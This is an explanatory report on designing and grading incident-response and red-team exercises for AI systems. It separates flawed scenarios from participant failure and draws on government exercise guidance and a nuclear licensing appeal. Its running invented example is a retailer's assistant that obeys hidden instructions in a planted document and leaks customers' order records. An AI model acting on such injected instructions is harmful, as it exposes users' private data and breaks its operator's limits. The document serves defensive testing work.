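# Grading incident-response and red-team exercises for deployed AI systems: telling flawed scenarios from participant failure

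## What a graded exercise is, and why a poor result can mislead

In an incident-response exercise, an organisation invents an emergency, presents it piece by piece to the people who would handle a real one, and watches what they do. In a red-team exercise, people or software (the red team) attack the organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Organisations that deploy AI systems have adopted both practices from older fields such as emergency management and computer security. They want to know whether staff would notice a chatbot handing out private data, how fast staff would stop it, and whether the safeguards around the model would work.

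In a graded exercise, an evaluator has a list of things the team ought to do and marks each one as done or missed. A team can get a low grade because it performed poorly, but it can also miss a step because the alert that should have prompted it never arrived, because the exercise staff gave contradictory instructions, or because the evaluator's list was wrong. An organisation that blames the team for such a result retrains people who did nothing wrong and leaves the actual problem unfixed.

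### Kinds of exercise and the people in them

In a discussion exercise, usually called a tabletop, participants hear a scenario and talk through what they would do. In a functional exercise, they do their jobs in real time in a simulated setting. Analysts search logs and managers take phone calls, but nobody touches the system that serves customers. In a live red-team exercise, the attack and the systems are real, and the defenders often do not know the attack is coming.

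In a tabletop exercise, evaluators have to take much of what participants say on trust. A participant can get credit for promising to revoke the assistant's access even if nobody on the night shift has the rights to do so. A live test would reveal that problem, but its results can be harder to interpret. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published findings from two live tests of critical-infrastructure organisations, carried out on ordinary networks at the organisations' request. Bennet (2026) describes both in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*. At one organisation, the attackers broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff ever flagging them. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the staff ignored alerts or their tools never raised any. At the other, the staff caught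 the first intrusion, so the attackers changed method and started again as if they were already inside, which meant the staff were taking a different test.

CISA's *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise Program Controller/Evaluator Handbook* is a useful guide to the roles in an exercise. It is a template for the emergency services and does not mention AI, so applying it to AI is an inference, but the roles carry over easily enough. Participants are the people, teams or AI agents whose performance the exercise examines. (CISA calls them players, and uses "participant" for nearly everyone involved.) Controllers give participants information and keep the scenario on course. They may clarify information, but they may not coach participants towards a particular response unless the script calls for it. Simulators play outsiders, such as reporters or, in an AI exercise, perhaps the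 company that supplied the model. Evaluators observe and grade.

### From an inject to a mark

An inject is a piece of scenario information that participants receive during the exercise, such as an alert or a phone call. In the handbook's scheme, the script for each inject lists its scenario time, recipient, responsible controller, type, a short description and the action that planners expect in reply. From the expected action, planners can derive a graded decision, which is one action or judgement, named before the exercise, that an evaluator will mark as correct or missed. The cue is the information that should lead participants to that decision.

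An inject does not always provide a cue. An alert can arrive on time from the right controller but lack a detail, such as an account name, without which nobody could know what to do. Cues can also depend on earlier play. CISA tells controllers to hold back some injects until players have "earned" the information by taking a required action, so missing one early action may leave a team without the cues for several later decisions.

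The evaluator marks each decision against an answer key, the list of actions that count as correct. CISA's evaluators instead compare performance with written targets and choose one of four ratings, from "Performed without Challenge" down to "Unable to be Performed". They also note any obvious reason why players missed a target, which helps. But all four ratings describe how the players did, and none covers an indeterminate result, where the exercise cannot show whether performance was adequate.

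Red-team exercises against an AI model often have no series of decisions to grade, so graders usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success. This rate can mislead for similar reasons. For example, if the definition counts any mention of an order number as a leak, harmless replies will raise the rate.

### An invented example: the retailer's assistant

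The following case and its numbers are invented. A retailer runs a customer-service assistant, a language model that answers questions about deliveries and can look up orders. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions where the assistant will read it. The assistant follows the instructions and leaks other customers' order records.

The retailer rehearses this incident with its response team, which faces 12 graded decisions. Suppose the first inject is a customer's complaint that the assistant showed them a stranger's address. The address is the cue, and the graded decision is to treat the complaint as a possible data leak instead of a routine bug. The evaluators mark seven decisions correct and record misses on numbers 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which gives the team a score of 58 per cent. A manager who sees only that score will probably order more training.

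The type of incident can also affect the marks. Raunak and Cihon (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. They classed prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a model's input, as an attack, so the retailer's leak belongs in the first category.

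The leak falls outside a newer category, the "SI control incident", defined in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). (SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directs federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The category covers significant actions that an AI agent takes in breach of the operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an adversary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* concludes that actions produced by a prompt injection count as instructed. If the retailer's answer key wrongly classified the leak as a control incident, a team that classified it correctly would lose a mark.

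### Five causes of a poor result

A recorded miss can have any of five causes. The table shows how each could produce the same miss in an exercise like the retailer's, where a team should cut off the assistant's access to order records but isn't credited with doing so.

| Cause | Definition | How it could produce the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario fault | A missing, false or impossible element in the scenario as written or built | The writers forgot to put the leak into the logs that the team searches |
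| Control fault | An error by controllers during the exercise, such as contradictory injects or an unplanned hint | A controller playing the software supplier mistakenly tells the team that the access is already off |
| Grading fault | A wrong answer key, a wrong observation or a wrong mark | The team cuts the access and announces it in a chat channel that the evaluator is not following |
| Participant error | A missed or wrong action by participants who had the cue and the means to act on it | The team reads the log entry, has the switch to hand and decides to wait |
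| Plan or tool fault | A weakness in the organisation's own procedures or equipment that participants followed or used correctly | The team follows the response plan, which requires approval from a director who left last year |

Scenario, control and grading faults are problems with the exercise. If one of them is the only cause of a miss, the miss is no evidence of how the team would handle a real leak. Participant errors and plan or tool faults are problems within the organisation that would probably hurt it in a real incident too. Participant errors need different fixes from plan or tool faults, because training does little for people who followed a bad plan exactly.

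The definition of participant error is deliberately narrow and requires that participants had "the means to act." Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in an abstract for a NIST workshop (*Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026) that recovery from an AI incident needs engineers and data scientists who know the model's history but may never have taken part in an incident response. He wants them in tabletop exercises. Suppose the answer key requires a team to roll back the model, but nobody invited the one engineer who can do it. The team's failure to roll it back is not a participant error. The fault may lie in the response plan, if it also leaves the engineer out, or in the exercise, if the team could have phoned her in a real incident.

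Causes can also combine, as when an inattentive analyst receives a vague alert. Some ordinary exercise rules make scenario faults harder to spot. CISA warns players that parts of a scenario may seem implausible and asks them to accept this. That is sensible when time is short, but it also gives a team that receives a garbled alert a good reason to carry on without complaint. The handbook has some remedies. Controllers record artificial features that interfere with realism, players announce their actions and keep their own logs (which often include activity that staff missed), and feedback forms invite comments on the design. All of these provide evidence about causes if somebody compares it with the marks.

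No published standard for AI exercises appears to sort misses by cause in this way. Without that sorting, the retailer's 58 per cent is almost impossible to interpret. The team has a serious problem if all five misses were participant errors, but if they all came from faults in the exercise, they are no evidence that it did anything wrong. The seven correct marks also need checking, because a controller's careless hint can give a team the answer.

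### Exercises that explore and exercises that measure

This is much less of a worry when the organisers only want ideas. In an exploratory exercise, they put people into a situation to see what problems and proposals come up. A graded exercise measures performance against answers set in advance.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven exploratory two-hour games that the research organisation ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard template, and RAND looked across the games for recurring themes, capabilities that players wanted and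 playbooks they recommended.

One theme was that players struggled to work out who was behind the campaign in time to respond. In a graded exercise, that would count as a miss, and someone would have to ask whether the players were slow or the scenario gave them too little information. RAND's published account mentions no scoring, so RAND could treat the difficulty as a finding about such campaigns. A bad scenario can still spoil an exploratory game by steering everyone towards the wrong problem, but the players aren't blamed for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) had earlier summarised four runs of another scenario on the same platform, in which a simulated committee recommended a government response to a robot insurgency.

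CISA's exercises on AI incidents have a similar emphasis. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Over four hours, participants including OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA worked through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and how they would share information about it. A second exercise, which included companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, tested a draft playbook for cooperation. CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 and said about 150 specialists had taken part across the two exercises, which Microsoft and Scale AI hosted.

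Neither CISA exercise seems to have been graded. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives: explore opportunities for sharing information, examine companies' response procedures, identify areas for improvement, and assess capabilities, needs and priorities. The last comes closest to measurement, but CISA's public accounts mention no answer key, mark or score. The second exercise tested the draft playbook, so CISA was looking for plan faults, as defined above.

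The agenda on NIST's website for its workshop on AI incident management, held on 14 May 2026, consists of talks, a panel and breakout discussions, so the workshop was not an exercise. More than 400 people took part, and NIST announced the resulting report, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updated incident-response guidelines and new resources for model developers among the plans for future work.

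Exercises appear there mainly as future work. The workshop discussions touched on tabletop exercises about AI-agent failures, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that such exercises could help a planned community of practitioners find the most urgent gaps, and that NIST has set no deadlines for its proposed guidance. The voluntary practices of October 2026 also include drills, according to National Law Review.

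So on the public record none of these events was a graded exercise, though companies may well grade their own in private. Anyone who wants rules for grading has to borrow them from fields that have done it for longer, and then judge whether each rule suits AI.

### Why AI systems are harder to test

ExecutiveGov reported from the NIST workshop that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce afterwards. In a graded exercise, this variation can also determine whether the incident happens at all. Suppose the retailer lets a test copy of its assistant read the planted document, and the trick works seven times out of ten. If two teams each take the exercise once, the chance that one sees a leak and the other does not is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. The team without a leak has no cue, and an evaluator who follows the answer key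 mechanically will mark it as having missed a leak that never happened. Staff can replay a recorded leak to give both teams the same cue, but a recording cannot respond to anything the team does.

Someone also has to establish afterwards what the assistant actually output. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike, in his abstract for the NIST workshop, described AI infrastructure as ephemeral and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity warned that forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident, presumably a record of the model version, settings, prompts and documents needed to rerun the events. Graders can face the same problem. If nobody kept the assistant's output, there may be no way to show that the cue reached the team, and the grader may have to call a miss indeterminate.

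Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. If the retailer's assistant could leak every record within a minute, no team could pass a graded decision that requires a person to stop the leak in that time. The miss might still be worth recording as a fault in the plan or tools, since the retailer has no automatic cut-off, but it would be strange to blame the people on shift.

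The system being tested can also change between exercises. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to map the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, deployed systems can evolve, degrade or produce unexpected outputs, and gradual decline is hard to detect. Saul's abstract also warns that silent drift in a model's behaviour may not set off conventional alerts. An answer key that was right in spring can therefore be wrong by autumn. If the retailer's supplier updates the model between two exercises, the same planted document may cause it to release far more records than before, or none. A team that goes from seven correct marks to ten may have learned something, or it may have faced an easier incident.

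## Preparing an exercise so that causes can be told apart

After a poor result, evaluators need to know what the team should have seen and when, and which responses would have been right. Only the organisers can supply this information, and it is reliable only if they wrote it down before play began. Six preparation steps will produce it, and their order matters because later steps rely on documents from earlier ones.

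1. Name the decisions that evaluators will grade.
2. For each decision, list the cue, its delivery time, the acceptable actions and the clause of the response plan behind them.
3. Keep one agreed record of what is true in the scenario.
4. Check every inject against that record and against earlier injects.
5. Ask a team that had no part in the writing to play the exercise, to show that someone can solve it.
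6. Brief the controllers and give one person authority over changes.

These steps come mostly from general emergency planning, so applying them to AI incidents is an inference. The main American source is *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The programme still seems to be in use, since the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requested comments on its documentation in June. In Britain, the UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), which the Cabinet Office helped to develop, covers similar material and is voluntary.

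### Graded decisions and their cues

Planners should choose which decisions to grade before they write the scenario. The UK Resilience Academy similarly advises planners to let objectives shape the scenario. Grading adds another reason for this order, because evaluators who choose what to mark after the exercise will notice whatever went visibly wrong. The team could then get a poor score on decisions that nobody designed the scenario to test.

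In a useful model objective from HSEEP, staff of the fictional Central City must receive, develop and send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, following the Communications Annex of the city's emergency plan. The objective specifies the action, the time limit and the plan, but a grader would still have to decide whether the 15 minutes begin when a controller sends the notification or when someone at the city reads it, and whether a queued alert counts as sent.

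Suppose decision 4 in the retailer's exercise is to cut off the assistant's access to order records. The table shows an invented entry for this decision beside the matching part of HSEEP's master scenario events list, the script controllers work from.

| Item | The retailer's entry for decision 4 | Matching field in an HSEEP script |
|---|---|---|
| Graded decision | Cut off the assistant's access to order records | Expected participant response |
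| Cue | A log extract in which one conversation pulls up 60 customers' orders | Message |
| Delivery time | 09:40, by email to the analyst on duty | Scenario time, mode and recipient |
| Acceptable actions | Revoke the assistant's database key, take the assistant offline, or order the on-call engineer to do either | No field for alternatives |
| Latest time | 10:00 | None |
| Plan clause | Section 3.2, on containing a leak before investigating it | None |
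| Means to act | The on-call engineer has the necessary rights and is taking part | None |

HSEEP covers time limits and procedures in its evaluation guides, which contain performance targets with a timeframe and tasks that planners can take from the organisation's own plans. But the cue is then in one document and the deadline in another, so writers may edit one without updating the other.

Listing only one "expected participant response" is probably a bigger risk. A team that takes the whole assistant offline has stopped the leak, but an evaluator whose script mentions only the database key may record a miss. Writers won't think of every good response, but they can ask colleagues who know the systems how they would stop the leak, and add any sound answer to the script.

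The plan clause helps separate participant errors from faults in the plan. If the retailer's plan requires staff to investigate before they contain the incident, a team that leaves the access on for an hour has followed the plan. If the writers find no clause, either they have discovered a gap in the plan before the exercise begins, or the decision reflects only their own opinion of good practice and they should reconsider grading it.

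### One record of what is true

Several people usually write a large exercise, and each has a slightly different version of the story in mind. HSEEP addresses this with a document called Ground Truth, which records the details that must stay consistent while staff develop and run the exercise. A Ground Truth Advisor is responsible for those details during play.

The retailer's record might show that the planted document entered the system at 08:10, that the first leak followed at 08:30, and that the assistant will have exposed 214 customers' orders by 10:00 if nobody intervenes. It should also include facts that appear in none of the injects, because participants will ask about them. If someone phones the payments department to ask whether card numbers leaked too, the controller who answers needs to know.

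The record should also list any reports that the writers withhold on purpose. The UK Resilience Academy gives an example of optimism bias in which people hear no reports of some damage and conclude that the damage isn't happening. An exercise can test for this by withholding a report, but participants can't tell a withheld report from one that a writer forgot. A line such as "the Dublin office reports nothing until 10:30 because its phones are down" shows that the writers intended the silence.

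HSEEP lists "All Participants" as the audience for the Ground Truth document. If that includes the players, a graded exercise should depart from the doctrine. Controllers and evaluators need the document, but players shouldn't see it until the exercise is over, because it contains most of the answers.

### Checking the injects

Twenty injects form 190 pairs that could contradict each other (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and few planning teams will check them all carefully. If everyone writes from the same record, comparing each of the 20 injects with it will catch most conflicts. To catch conflicts over details that the record doesn't mention, someone should also read the injects in the order participants will receive them and note each new fact.

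An inject can also contradict the participants' actions. For example, the script might have a customer complain at 10:05 that the assistant has "just now" shown her a stranger's order. If the team cut off the assistant's access at 09:45, the complaint is impossible, and a sensible team may conclude that its fix failed and spend half an hour looking for a second leak. Under HSEEP, staff note the time when players act earlier than expected and let play continue, which is reasonable but makes such conflicts more likely. For each inject, the checker should therefore ask whether it would still make sense if the team had already taken the expected action. The retailer could fix the conflict in this example by having the customer complain about a chat from 09:15.

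The checker should also ask what happens if the team never takes the expected action. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. The exercises ran on a web platform that can release an inject when a team reaches a milestone, such as blocking an address on a simulated firewall. Designers who hurried this part tended to produce exercises that seemed sound but stalled when trainees missed an action the designer had thought obvious. The evidence is modest, since it comes from trainee questionnaires and focus groups with eight instructors. But the problem is plausible, and it would also arise in paper-based exercises where controllers withhold information until players take a particular action.

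For the retailer, this means tracing which earlier actions release the cue for each decision. If a team sees the 09:40 extract only by requesting the logs, the writers can keep and record that dependency, or they can send the extract at 09:40 whether or not the team requests them.

An AI assistant may help with the checking. Vykopal and colleagues found that generative AI, given a description of the scenario, was useful for spotting gaps in milestone coverage, but it did not replace human judgement about whether the logic was sound.

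### Intended and accidental contradictions

Some contradictions belong in an exercise. Suppose a controller playing the assistant's supplier phones at 09:50 to say the leak has stopped, but the order system's log shows the assistant still looking up strangers' orders at 09:52. A good team checks the log before it stands down. The same call would be a control fault if the controller had misread the script and the log did not show whether the leak had stopped.

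The planned contradiction is a fair test because it meets three conditions. The record shows that the supplier is wrong and why (perhaps its support desk is looking at yesterday's dashboard). The participants can open the log, or reach somebody who can, before the deadline. Under the answer key, a team gets credit for checking, or for keeping the access off while it checks. An accidental contradiction usually meets none of these conditions. For example, one writer puts 60 affected customers in an alert, another puts 600 in a manager's email, and a participant who calls to ask gets whichever number the controller has seen.

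One could object that this is too fussy. Real incidents are full of conflicting reports that nobody has checked for consistency. A team that fails when two numbers disagree will also fail in a real leak, so it should not be excused because the disagreement was a typing error. This objection has some merit, since an exercise with every conflict removed would be too easy, and a team that never verifies anything could score better than it should.

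In a real leak, conflicting reports are about something that happened. Some number of customers lost their data, and a team that checks the logs or calls the supplier has a chance of getting closer to that number. In a botched exercise there may be no right number to find, and the team that investigates most carefully may waste the most time. A test of whether a team can establish the truth is therefore fair only if these participants had a way to do so in the time available. Real teams sometimes have to act without one, and an exercise can test that too, provided that the grading key requires only a sensible precaution and not knowledge of which report was true.

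Standard briefings can undermine a planned contradiction. CISA's template for tabletop exercises has players assume that "events occur as they are presented" and that there are no trick questions. A participant who took this literally would be right to believe the supplier. The template also limits players to the communication methods in an exercise directory, so a team can't verify a claim by contacting anyone outside it. An organiser who plants a false report should change the briefing to say that characters in the scenario may be mistaken or lying, but that anything a controller says outside a role is true. The organiser should also check that the directory includes the contacts players need to find out the truth.

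### The trial run

The people who write an exercise know where the clues are, so they are poor judges of whether anyone else can find them. A team that had no part in the writing should play the exercise first, with the same briefing, tools and time limits as the real participants.

Both guides recommend rehearsals, but mostly for other purposes. HSEEP uses them to confirm that staff understand their duties, the timing and the equipment. The UK Resilience Academy suggests that control staff test and refine how they run a stress test (its name for a scenario that responds to players' decisions), and that players practise with the conferencing tools. These rehearsals would not show whether a newcomer can get from the 09:40 log extract to the decision to cut off the assistant's access. Vykopal and colleagues come closer, since they insist on testing the scenario's logic before delivery to check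 that it works as its designers intended.

If the trial team solves the exercise, the organisers know that it can be solved, though one success is little evidence of how hard it is. A failure can be difficult to interpret, because the team may have played badly. In a trial, however, unlike in the real exercise, the organisers can stop, show the team the intended cue, and ask whether it appeared on their screens and what they took it to mean. If it appeared and the team members agree that they should have acted on it, the scenario is probably sound.

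The trial also checks the deadlines. Suppose competent outsiders need 25 minutes to cut off the access and the key allows 20. If the writers made up that limit, they should change it. If it comes from the retailer's plan, they should keep it, and the retailer has early evidence that its plan may allow too little time.

An attack on a live model needs more than one attempt. Even if the planted document works in ten trials out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. This uncertainty is another reason to use a recorded leak as the cue.

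People who take part in the trial cannot be participants later and need to keep quiet about what they saw. CISA asks players who learn about a scenario in advance to tell a controller. A small company with no second team could give the injects, one at a time, to a colleague who hasn't read the script. This is a weaker test, but it should still expose a missing account name.

### Controllers and changes

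HSEEP's controller training covers the objectives, script, delivery methods, timeline, communications plan and evaluation criteria. For a graded exercise, controllers also need the record of what is true in the scenario, a list of the intended contradictions, and instructions for handling questions that neither document answers. The safest reply to such a question is "I'll find out", followed by a call to the person in charge of the record, because an improvised answer adds a fact that nobody else knows about.

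Both guides allow staffing shortcuts that are risky here. Under HSEEP, one person may act as both controller and evaluator when resources are short, so the person who delivered a garbled inject could also grade the response to it. The UK Resilience Academy suggests that some control staff may be a secondary training audience, so people who are still learning would deliver the cues.

Someone will want to change the script during play. CISA has a senior controller coordinate decisions about significant changes, and in British stress tests the exercise controller has the final say on routine decisions. HSEEP divides the work among a script manager, who decides whether to release extra injects; a Ground Truth Advisor, who protects the details; and a lead controller, who manages the staff. In a graded exercise, one named person should approve every change after comparing it with the record and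 the list of graded decisions, then tell all the controllers and log the time.

Even small adjustments during an exercise can make it harder to tell a flawed scenario from participant failure. British control staff may add or delete injects in a live exercise to vary its pace, but a deleted inject can be the only cue for a decision an hour later. HSEEP's "contingency inject" gives players another chance when they haven't taken an expected action. But if the original inject was an email that never arrived, and a controller sends a second, clearer prompt, the team will be recorded as needing help. Before releasing the extra inject, the manager should find out whether the original reached anyone.

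The guides say much less about an inject that turns out wrong. HSEEP's script has a notes field for differences between planned and actual events, and British control staff may intervene to correct or stop unrealistic play. But neither HSEEP's rules for controlling and running an exercise nor the British advice on delivery explains whether to retract a false statement, whom to tell, or how to treat decisions that depended on it.

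Organisers will have to write that rule themselves. Suppose a controller mistakenly says that the assistant's access is already off. The person in charge could announce a correction to everyone, outside the story, or could make the statement true by turning the access off. The second option keeps the story going but removes decision 4, because the team has nothing left to cut off. Either way, the log should show who heard the false statement, when, and which graded decisions it affected.

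### What to fix and log for an AI system

When an AI system is part of the exercise, graders must also be able to reconstruct what it did. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investment firm In-Q-Tel, recommends that an organisation's AI incident policy include procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident and chain-of-custody instructions for the affected systems and data. The slides give these only as headings for real incidents and don't list log fields, so the details in the next table are inferred from what a grader would need.

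| Item | Fix before the exercise | Log during the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, if the supplier offers one | The version and settings behind each output |
| System instructions (the standing text that shapes the assistant's behaviour) | The exact wording | Every edit, with its author and time |
| Tool permissions | What the assistant may read, send or change | Every use of a tool, including refused attempts |
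| Retrieved documents | The whole collection, including the planted document | The passages that the assistant received before each answer |
| Outputs | Whether participants will see live or recorded answers | The complete text and time of each answer |
| Injects | The planned time and channel | When each one left, when it arrived and when someone opened it |

Fixing these things means that exercise staff do not change them. Participants may have good reasons to change them, since decision 4 requires them to revoke a tool permission. The log has to show who made each change. If an engineer outside the exercise cut off the assistant's access at 09:35 during routine maintenance, the team should neither gain nor lose a mark for it.

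The retrieved documents are easy to overlook when recording an exercise. The retailer's assistant can follow the hidden instructions only if its search tool finds the planted document and passes it on. If the tool picks a different document during the exercise, there will be no leak, and without a record of the retrieved passages nobody will be able to tell why.

CISA tells controllers to note when they deliver each inject, but graders need to know when the participants received it. If an email sent at 09:40 is held in a spam filter for 15 minutes, the team has five minutes to meet a 10:00 deadline, not 20. The clocks on all the computers involved should also agree, because one that runs ten minutes fast can make an on-time response look late.

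Software can do much of this work. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used automatically logs emails, tool use and milestones. It also stores each scenario in files, so staff can rerun it under consistent conditions. All logs should go to a separate system that participants can't alter. In the retailer's exercise, taking the assistant offline is an acceptable action, and evidence stored with the assistant could be lost.

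### Two published scenarios under the same checks

In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about AI failures. In one scenario, as Brennen describes it, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that officials have been using to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. The scenario is a good premise for a discussion, but a grader would have to add a lot to it.

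Suppose the graded decision is to warn the officials that the tool's verdict may be wrong. Discovering that the tool is biased isn't enough to prompt that warning, because the bias may be irrelevant if the tool makes more mistakes on speakers of one language and the person in the video speaks another. So the inject needs to include the error rates, the groups they apply to, the tool's verdict on this video and a description of who appears in it. The writers would have to specify in the key whether a caveat is enough or the team must withdraw the verdict, and in the script when the officials will act. They also have to decide whether the video is genuine. Otherwise, if a participant sends it to a second laboratory, a controller will have to make up the result.

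A second graded decision might be whether to stop using the tool. Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Such a plan would contain the clause on which this decision is based. If the organisation has no plan and the team hesitates, the evaluators should consider whether the missing plan was the cause before they blame the team.

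The sample scenario in CISA's tabletop template could leave participants unsure which communications still work, a problem that AI exercises could share. In the scenario, which isn't about AI, hackers threaten a city's utilities and communications, then a car bomb explodes in a restaurant district during a power cut, with communications "compromised or disabled". The objectives include sharing information with the public and other agencies, so a grader would need to know which channels have failed, when they failed and how participants find out. The template also has players telephone exercise staff who play outside organisations. Unless staff explain in the briefing whether those phones work in the story, one team might use them to send a warning while another, having read the scenario more carefully, assumes that it can't.

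## Finding the cause of each poor result

When an exercise ends, the organisers have the marks and the logs they kept during play. To explain a miss, someone has to work out what the participants knew at that moment, what they could have done and what they did. Nobody can tell whether the participants made an error without first checking that they had the cue and the means to act.

### The questions, in order

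| Question | Evidence | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cue reach the participants in time? | The message with its attachments, and the times at which it left, arrived and first appeared on a screen | Scenario fault if the writers left it out; control fault if a controller failed to send it |
| Did another inject contradict the cue, and could participants settle the conflict? | All injects in order of arrival, the record of what is true in the scenario, and the sources that participants could consult | Scenario fault if the conflict is in the script; control fault if a controller created it |
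| Was the expected action right under the plan and the facts that participants could see? | The plan clause, the contents of participants' screens and advice from someone who knows the systems | Grading fault |
| Did a controller help, hinder or change anything? | Controllers' logs, and recordings of calls and chat | Control fault |
| Did the evaluator observe correctly? | System logs, participants' own notes and other evaluators' notes | Grading fault |
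| Did participants follow the plan and use their tools correctly, and fail anyway? | The text of the plan, the commands they entered and any error messages | Plan or tool fault |
| Did they have the cue and the means to act, and still miss? | The answers to all the other questions, and the participants' own explanation | Participant error |

The order of these checks can vary slightly. If the system log shows that the team cut off the assistant's access at 09:51, the evaluator overlooked it and nobody needs to investigate the cue. But reviewers should still consider participant error last. People under pressure make mistakes, so a reviewer who starts by asking what the team got wrong will find something, and may never check whether the alert arrived.

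The cause of a poor result can also depend on where a cue got lost. Suppose a spam filter catches an alert meant for the retailer's analyst. The fault is in the retailer's own tools if the filter would also catch a real alert, but in the exercise if it caught this one only because of the special address the exercise staff used.

Every exercise has flaws, and a team that did badly has an incentive to look for them, so this list could excuse too much. A flaw excuses a miss only if it explains the miss, and participants who lacked information could often have asked for it. Both points came up repeatedly in a dispute over a nuclear operator's licence, which seems to be the most detailed public example of this kind of review. The dispute concerned one person's examination in a power-station simulator, so applying it to AI exercises is an inference.

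### The licensing appeal

In spring 2012, Charlissa Smith, who worked at the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia, took the US exam for senior reactor operators. She passed the written paper but failed the simulator test, in which a small crew handles scripted equipment failures while examiners grade each person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision* (2014), a ruling by three administrative judges, describes what followed.

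Smith asked for a review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed three staff members from outside the region that had examined her. *Informal Review Results*, a draft report from October 2012, describes their method. They first rebuilt the sequence of events from Smith's written account, the original grading, the examiners' rough notes and timelines, and a group interview with the examiners. Next they compared each criticised action with the scenario script and decided whether an error had occurred. Once they had found an error, they looked for its root cause and then assigned the error to one or two "rating factors", the narrow skills that make up each competency on the score sheet.

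Smith contested the grading of seven events, along with her marks for communication. The table gives the panel's conclusions on the seven events.

| Event | The examiners' criticism | The panel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature fell below its permitted band | She moved the control rods too late | No error: she had asked to move them in time, and her supervisor dealt with other failures first |
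| A water tank leaked for 19 minutes | She did not recommend closing the valves | No error: the script gave that job to a colleague |
| The crew tried to block a safety signal too early | She did not make sure that pressure was below 2,000 psi | No error: one instrument read 1,998, and her order followed the written procedure |
| A pump in the turbine's hydraulic controls stopped | She wrongly believed that the standby pump had failed to start by itself | Error upheld, under different rating factors |
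| A pressure instrument failed | She never returned the heaters to automatic control | Error upheld, with more rating factors |
| A level instrument failed | She did not understand why a flow valve then closed | Error upheld, with a second rating factor |
| A heat exchanger lost its cooling | She did not take manual control until told to, then pressed the wrong arrow | Error upheld, with a second rating factor |

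Two of these events show how much a finding can depend on one piece of evidence. Smith said that during the tank leak her supervisor had told her to keep watching the reactor. The examiners had no note or memory of this, but the supervisor confirmed it in a signed statement, and the panel found it "highly plausible". She made the same claim about the heat exchanger, but the supervisor's statement did not support it, so the panel treated the order as unknown and upheld the error. The panel also pointed out that the script assigned this event to her position and that she had stayed close to the controller throughout.

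The panel was not easily persuaded by Smith's complaints about the exercise. She argued that the pump's pressure gauge was hard to read from her desk, and the panel replied that she could have asked a colleague for the reading. She suggested that a new failure had distracted the crew from the flow valve, but the two failures were about 20 minutes apart. She also argued that the heater task had no right answer, because automatic control would have pushed the pressure above its limit of 2,250 psi. The panel found that she could have lowered the pressure from 2,248 to about 2,235 psi before switching the heaters over. Reviewers should make the same kind of check whenever a team says that a task was impossible.

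The safety signal is harder to classify. Two status lights had to go out before the crew could block the signal, and one was still lit. The procedure didn't mention the lights. In the terms this report uses for AI exercises, the examiners' mark was a grading fault, and the procedure probably had a plan fault too, since a crew could follow it exactly and still fail to block the signal. Even so, the panel thought someone who understood the plant very well would have waited for both lights to go out.

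### How the appeal ended

Smith passed in the panel's drafts from September and early October 2012. The examiners then sent a ten-page critique, and the head of the licensing branch emailed the panel to say which changes would uphold her failing result. The final report included those changes. Smith demanded a hearing, and in March 2014 the judges ruled for her and ordered the commission's staff to issue the licence, provided she met any remaining requirements, such as those for health. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* has a section headed "The Operator License Issued by the NRC", which suggests that she received the licence.

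The dispute was about how the panel labelled the errors, since both sides largely agreed on the basic facts. A candidate normally needed more than 1.80 out of 3 in each of six competencies. A candidate who scored between 1.00 and 1.80 for communication could still pass with at least 2.00 in each of the other five. In the panel's final grading, Smith scored 1.60 for communication and 1.66 for operating the controls.

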